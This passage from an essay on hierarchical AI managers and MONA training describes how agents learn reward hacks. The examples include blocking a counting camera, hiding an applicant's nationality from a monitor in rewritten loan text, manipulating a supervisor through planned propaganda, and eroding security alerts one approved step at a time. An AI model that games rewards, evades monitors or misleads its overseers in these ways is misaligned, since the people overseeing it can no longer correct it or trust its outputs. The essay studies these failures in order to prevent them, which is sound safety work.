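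ToolOrchestra also compares a manager before and after training, with the same workers. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score as a manager from 30.6% to 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 68.9% to 76.3% on FRAMES, while the average cost fell from 27.6 cents to 9.2 cents. As with E3-Orch, better foresight is only one possible cause. The manager may also have learned which model is good at what, or improved at general reasoning, since the training data included many reasoning problems.

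Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes commercial successors to Trinity and the Conductor. Fugu sends each input to a single worker, while Fugu-Ultra writes plans of up to five steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7%, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best worker in the comparison. Fugu scored 59.0%, about ten points less than it might have scored by always choosing Opus. The comparison with Opus is rough because the workers' scores are those reported by their makers where available, possibly under different conditions.

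### Planning or routing

Much of what these managers do looks like routing, which means sending each piece of work to the model that handles it best. A perfect router would correctly answer every question that at least one worker can answer alone. Xu and colleagues calculated this ceiling for their four tests, and Trinity came close to it on three of them, so routing alone could account for those scores. When they used GPT-5 for every role, the average score fell from 70.4 to 66.0, a bigger drop than when they removed the Thinker. They also found that a simple classifier could use the manager's internal activity to identify, without error, which of the four tests a question came from. With that information, even a tiny trained layer can learn which model to call.

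Trinity's 20,000 parameters, at 16 bits each, could hold the 12-aisle table almost twice over, so storage isn't what keeps it from planning. But the layer that makes the choice scores each option only once, so any search would have to happen in the network beneath it, and training leaves most of that network unchanged. Trinity's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 82.3% with two turns to 86.3% with six, though extra turns also allow more attempts and checking.

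The Conductor does plan in a modest sense, because it sets up early steps for the sake of later ones. During training, it came to use more planning and checking steps and to write longer plans for programming problems than for multiple-choice questions. Learned templates could produce all of that, but it is harder for them to explain a variant that can read the result of its first plan and write another. This variant replans only within a single question. On BigCodeBench, a programming test where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, it shifted work to Claude and Gemini in its second plan, and the score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%.

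ToolOrchestra's manager makes the longest series of decisions of the three and writes out its reasoning before each one. It can also direct models that weren't used in its training, based on written descriptions of what they do well. With an unfamiliar set of models, it scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 17.8% for the best untrained manager. Directing unfamiliar models takes more than a table of orders for particular workers, but a good router could do it.

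The manager needs some foresight to decide when to stop, since it has to judge whether more work would improve the result. Zhang reviewed the field up to May 2026 and found no method that explicitly used reinforcement learning to train this decision. Trinity leaves much of the decision to the Verifier.

In the longest task in Sakana AI's report, an agent repeatedly adjusts the training of a small language model over 123 experiments, which take about 14 hours. Fugu-Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774 over three runs, and the best single model reached 0.9781. The difference is smaller than the spread between runs of the same system, so it is weak evidence that the manager improved long-range research.

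None of this shows that a small manager can't plan over long spans. Developers trained these managers on individual tasks, most of them short, and never rewarded them for anything that happened after a task ended.

### A manager with no room for the harmful outcome

A small manager offers the most protection if it can't represent the harmful outcome. If a search manager's map contains only waypoints and the loading bay, it can't plan to disable a monitor, because its predictions never include monitors.

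Part of this can be provable if the manager's observation and memory are tightly limited. Suppose the manager receives three bits of information before each order, remembers nothing and follows a fixed rule. It can distinguish only eight situations, so its entire policy is a list of eight orders that a person could read. If none of those bits depends on whether the monitor is on, the manager can't wait until the monitor is off. Trinity's manager is much less limited because it receives the full transcript of the task at every turn.

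Even the eight-order manager could do harm. Like the table manager, it could learn by accident to switch off the monitor if that raised the return during training.

A further problem is that language-model workers can supply the harmful plan themselves. A manager can ask one worker what to do next and have another carry out the answer, without representing any of the answer's content. Trinity already divides the work in roughly this way. Its manager chooses which worker thinks and which acts, and the plan reaches the next worker through the transcript.

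Developers would need to test a manager's limits before relying on them. Probes like those in the Sokoban studies could show whether its internal activity encodes the harmful outcome, although a probe may fail only because the information is encoded in another form. Testers could also tell the manager that a particular order now leads to that outcome, or no longer does, and see whether its choices change. This test would have to include the manager's transcripts, files and instructions. Repeating it with larger managers over the same workers would show how much larger a manager can be before this information starts to change its choices. To find plans that come from the workers, testers could replace the workers that draft plans with weaker models and compare how the whole system behaves.

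The results would apply only to the workers tested. Sakana AI sees it as an advantage of its approach that new models can join the pool as they are released, and that users can change the pool without retraining the manager. So a manager can get better plans from its workers each time someone upgrades them, without getting bigger itself.

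## Changing what the manager is trained on

Having the manager make decisions less often, giving it fewer subgoals to choose from, or shrinking its network doesn't change its objective. It still learns from the return for the whole task, so distant outcomes still shape its choices. Developers could instead set the discount factor between its decisions to 0, so that it learns nothing from what happens after the current subgoal. But the warehouse manager would then never send a robot to the charger, because the benefits of charging come later. Developers would need another way to train the manager to treat charging as useful.

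### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives that job to an overseer, which can be a person, a team or another model. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the method in *MONA* to prevent reward hacks that take more than one step. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

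immediate reward + expected sum of later rewards

Under MONA, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to, and training gives the action no credit for rewards at later steps.

Suppose a camera counts deliveries, and a robot can get the same parcel counted twice by first stacking boxes in front of the camera. Stacking the boxes earns no reward by itself, but ordinary training credits it with the double-counted parcels that follow, so the robot learns to do it. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no reason to put boxes there will give the action a low score. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the trick, as long as other actions look more useful.

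Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram of the training process to prove that an agent under MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to raise its current approval, for instance by misleading the overseer about what an action will do. MONA also can't prevent a hack that the agent can complete within a single step.

### Three tests against ordinary training

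Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial settings. Both agents received the same feedback at each step and differed only in whether later rewards affected what they learned about earlier actions.

In one setting, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but it isn't told to check whether they cover the whole problem. The first model can therefore cheat by writing correct tests that almost any code would pass.

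In another setting, the same language model handles loan applications. It rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. An agent that conveys nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor detecting it can therefore score higher than one that removes it.

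The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The reward is 1 for each box pushed in and -0.01 for every other step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can score twice.

| Setting | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, then code | High measured score, but poor code and tests that are easy to pass | Lower measured score, but better code when checked with hidden tests |
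| Loan decisions | Higher score than is possible without using nationality | About the best score possible without using nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Scores once, as intended |

The loan result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on reading a system's messages. The ordinary agent learned to avoid almost all of the monitor's penalties, so its rewritten applications looked acceptable. But when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not. In one example, the ordinary agent described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

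The programming result depends on a detail of the scoring. In a 2025 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, who worked on MONA, why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since those are correct too. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, even though nobody had asked it to. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests to make the later step easier, but good tests still had to score at least slightly higher than trivial ones. Lindner also regretted that the project had produced no realistic demonstrations, partly because language-model agents were too weak when it began.

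### What the overseer may know about outcomes

The overseer could make better forecasts by running the rest of the task, but this can undo the protection. In a version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten application. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its text, and the frozen model responded to the tone. The hack returned even though the agent never received credit for its own later decisions.

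*MONA* describes a range of ways to produce approval. At the safer end, overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. In the main experiments, the overseer judged how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, could identify valuable plans that the overseer doesn't understand. But traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that the score depends on cheating. At the far end, the overseer watches the whole task and gives the final reward as its approval, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary training.

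In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a small follow-up, Heath (2026) tried approval from learned models. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two. The table compares the best such run with two results that Heath took from DeepMind's released data.

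| Training | Episodes with the hack | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned-approval agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The zero in the last row is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and most of the pilot's settings were run only once. The pilot does show that replacing a perfect overseer with an approximate one can be difficult even on a 4 by 4 grid.

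### A manager trained one subgoal at a time

None of these settings has a manager that directs workers, so using MONA on a manager goes beyond what anyone has tested. The natural way to do it is to treat each subgoal as one step. In the manager's value equation, the overseer's approval A(s, g) would replace the term for everything that happens after the subgoal:

score(s, g) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(c−1)·r_c ] + A(s, g)

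In the earlier warehouse example, going to the shelf was worth 1, all of it immediate, and going to the charger was worth about 3, all of it later. With no approval, the manager chooses the shelf. If the overseer gives the charger an approval of 3 and the shelf 0, the manager chooses the charger, as it would if it had learned from the full return.

Now suppose the overseer doesn't know the battery is low, expects the robot to do equally well after either errand, and gives both an approval of 3. The shelf then scores 4 and the charger 3, so the manager sends the robot to the shelf, where its battery runs flat. A manager trained on the full return would learn that this is a mistake after the battery ran flat a few times, but the MONA manager will keep sending the robot to the shelf until the overseer's forecast improves.

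Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if approval equals the value of continuing optimally. They also prove that if approval equals the value of continuing as a particular expert would, and training works perfectly, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. A MONA manager could therefore outperform its overseer, because choosing the best of several proposed subgoals each time can produce a better plan than the overseer would have carried out alone.

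When each step is a subgoal, MONA's protection also depends on how broad the subgoals are. If the worker only walks to a waypoint, little can go wrong within one step. If the order is to persuade a guard, hours of conversation count as a single step, and before the manager's next decision the worker could do something harmful that raises the immediate reward. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the system can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. For a hierarchy, that limits how broad the manager's orders can be. The workers must also learn without the long-run return, or they could reintroduce the foresight that developers removed from the manager.

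Developers could relax the scheme by letting the manager learn from the next few subgoals and using approval only for what follows. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the hack more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which the agent did the task and left the camera alone. They could find it because they knew what the hack looked like.

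### The 2020 debate over approval

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that myopic training offered no clear safety benefit to make up for its drawbacks. Rohin Shah, later the senior author on MONA, defended myopic training in an online discussion.

Ngo objected that somebody still has to work out which actions lead to good results. Under ordinary training, a supervisor can wait for the reply to an agent's email before rewarding the agent, but under myopic training the supervisor has to judge the email when the agent sends it. To train an agent that is good at long tasks, the supervisor must predict the long-run value of the agent's actions. An agent trying to match those predictions may benefit from making the same ones, so it may learn to reason about long-run results even though its training is myopic.

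He supported this with a mathematical equivalence. Any approval function M also gives the correct long-run values for some ordinary reward function. With subgoals as actions, that reward function is

R(s, g, s′) = M(s, g) − γᶜ · max M(s′, g′)

where s′ is the state after the subgoal. In the corridor example, suppose the overseer approves each order by its long-run value. At the start, going right gets 5.47. At the next waypoint, the best order gets 6.05, and discounting that by ten steps also gives 5.47. The formula therefore assigns a reward of 0 to the first move right, which is exactly what the corridor pays for it. A manager trained myopically on these approvals and one trained on the corridor's full return would learn to make the same choices, and planning would help either of them.

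Shah agreed about reasoning, and accepted that giving approval is harder than giving rewards if people can specify the right rewards. He still defended approval because he thought a small error in it was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. A small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, because the agent searches for whatever scores highest over the whole task. In one of his examples, a boat-racing agent learned to go round in circles because that scored points, but a person judging each action would not have approved of this.

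Ngo replied that the difference shrinks once approval is good enough to be useful. If a supervisor approves of actions because they will lead to more berries, the agent can learn to gain power over the berry supply, just as it would if it were rewarded for berries. Shah answered that a supervisor who saw an agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo said that a supervisor giving rewards could penalise the same behaviour. They eventually agreed that much of their disagreement was about whether people can judge actions other than by estimating their consequences. Shah expected the supervisor to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and so able to judge actions in other ways.

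Ngo also described how an agent might manipulate a supervisor who only looks ahead. In the example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines the rest of the book, finds the propaganda persuasive and gives the paragraph a high score. A supervisor who can imagine the book more accurately judges the paragraph better but is also at greater risk of being manipulated.

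The MONA experiments give some support to both Shah's claim and Ngo's warning. Shah's claim fits the programming and loan results, where ordinary training exploited flaws in the feedback and MONA, using the same feedback, did not. Ngo's warning fits the version of the loan task in which approval came from running the task to the end. The experiments can't show how often each outcome will happen in practice, because the researchers designed the settings to contain a hack that ordinary training could find.

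Lindner accepted that a policy like Ngo's manipulative novelist could be optimal under myopic training, but thought training was unlikely to find it. The setup for a long scheme usually looks odd, so small steps towards it would tend to earn the agent less approval. Filan suggested a case where they might earn it more. A chemistry agent accidentally makes something mildly intoxicating, and the overseer approves because they predict that people who take it will rate the agent highly. Each slightly stronger version would then earn more approval. Lindner's only answer was that the later reward had leaked into the approval, which designers have to prevent.

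### Planning moves to the overseer

When MONA works as intended, the planning moves again, this time to the overseer, as the principle from the 2021 thread would lead us to expect. The manager sends the robot to the charger because the overseer has predicted that a charged robot will be more useful later. The manager may also plan, because predicting where a subgoal leads could help it predict the overseer's approval. In the terms of the earlier table, its thought may therefore be non-myopic even though its training is now myopic.

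The move can still improve safety. A manager trained on return learns any plan that works, including plans that nobody understands. Under MONA, the early steps of such a plan earn no extra reward unless the overseer can see a use for them. The overseer can also take a long time to judge each action. *MONA* suggests that a judgment during training could involve a tournament or an entire research project. The overseer doesn't have to act in the warehouse or have a stake in how many parcels the robots deliver.

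How much safety this adds depends on who the overseer is. Each training step needs an approval, and with a million steps, developers would probably have to use a model for most of them. If that model learned to forecast from the outcomes of earlier runs, it might rate blocking the counting camera highly because high scores tended to follow. The far-sighted training would then have moved up to the overseer, and the same questions would apply to it as to the manager.

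Language-model managers also have habits and knowledge from earlier training. MONA removes an incentive to learn long schemes during the new training, but it doesn't remove goals the model already has.

The drawback is that good plans also have to make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant, so an overseer might not have approved it. Filan doubted the example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement and measuring how far it could surpass the amateur, which would quantify the drawback. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still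 detect and fix most reward hacking.

### Fewer decisions to review

Moving the planning to the manager may help people supervise that planning, whether or not they use MONA. In the 1,000-step delivery, a person could quickly read all 20 of the manager's orders and ask why the robot is going to the monitoring room. They would learn much less about where the robot will end up from a flat agent's wheel movements.

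Yan and Lipton's method trains the manager on people's ratings of short pieces of work. They prove that, with a standard learning method for the workers, the average shortfall from the best hierarchical policy shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes reduce it to about a tenth. The guarantee holds only if people rate the pieces reliably and workers can reach every subgoal they receive.

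Feedback on the manager's own choices becomes important when people can only compare outputs. In the essay example, raters can tell which of two drafts makes the argument about cost better, but they may never learn whether the essay should include that argument, no matter how many pairs they compare. Someone therefore has to compare outlines as well.

Yan and Lipton consider two ways to ask for that comparison. Raters can judge an outline by how good the essay would be if the current workers wrote it, or by how good it would be if the workers wrote every part perfectly. The second question is easier because raters don't have to keep track of what the workers can currently do, but it gives biased answers while the workers are still learning.

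| Feedback people give | How the error shrinks |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of workers' outputs only, where these are enough | 1/√N_w |
| Also comparisons of outlines, assuming present workers | 1/√N_w + 1/√N_m |
| Also comparisons of outlines, assuming perfect workers | 1/⁴√N_w + 1/√N_m |

N_w is the number of human comparisons of the workers' outputs, and N_m is the number for the manager's outputs. Halving the part of the error that depends on the workers takes four times as many comparisons of the workers' outputs in the first two rows and 16 times as many in the last. These rates are theoretical, without experiments to support them, and rely on simplifying assumptions about how people's preferences depend on features of the work.

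Yan and Lipton's manager learns from the total of the ratings, so training still rewards it for choosing an early subgoal that raises later ratings. If an opening section could make raters more lenient about the rest of the essay, training would favour it. Yan and Lipton exclude this case by assuming that ratings are reliable, but MONA's programming setting has the same structure, and the ordinary agent there learned to write tests that made its next step easy. People who want the oversight benefits of subgoals therefore need to decide separately whether later ratings should count towards earlier subgoals.

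### When each order looks acceptable

A person who reviews subgoals one at a time can approve every part of a harmful plan, as with the robots that occupied both chargers. A manager whose orders have drifted from their stated meaning would be even harder to review. The loan agent shows that the problem can arise even in plain text. Its summaries did not mention nationality and its decisions were ordinary acceptances and rejections, but together they discriminated between applicants.

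An overseer may also approve an order without foreseeing the harmful method a capable worker will use to carry it out. Filan raised this worry about an agent that hands part of its task to another optimizer, such as a program, a company or another person. The overseer approves because it can see that the optimizer will pursue the stated goal. Managers hand off tasks this way every time they give a capable worker a broad order. For example, an overseer who approves the order "reduce the supplier's price" has not approved everything a worker might say to the supplier.

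In the 2020 debate, TurnTrout doubted that approval would often lead to a dangerous policy, because many separate judgements would have to err in the same direction. Ngo replied that the judgements aren't separate, since the same overseer makes all of them by the same standard. A small bias can therefore repeat at every step. Heath suggests this could matter in intrusion detection, where each adjustment to an alert threshold may be defensible while the system gradually stops detecting intrusions.

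Suppose a manager can order a worker to make a security system slightly less sensitive, and each order removes 5% of the remaining alerts. The reviewer sees fewer false alarms and approves each order. After 20 orders, 36% of the original alerts remain. A MONA manager could do this without planning anything, because every order earns approval by itself. Reviewers would be more likely to notice the loss if they compared each new setting with the original. A rule that no series of changes may remove more than 10% of the original alerts would block the third order, even if the reviewer saw nothing wrong with it.
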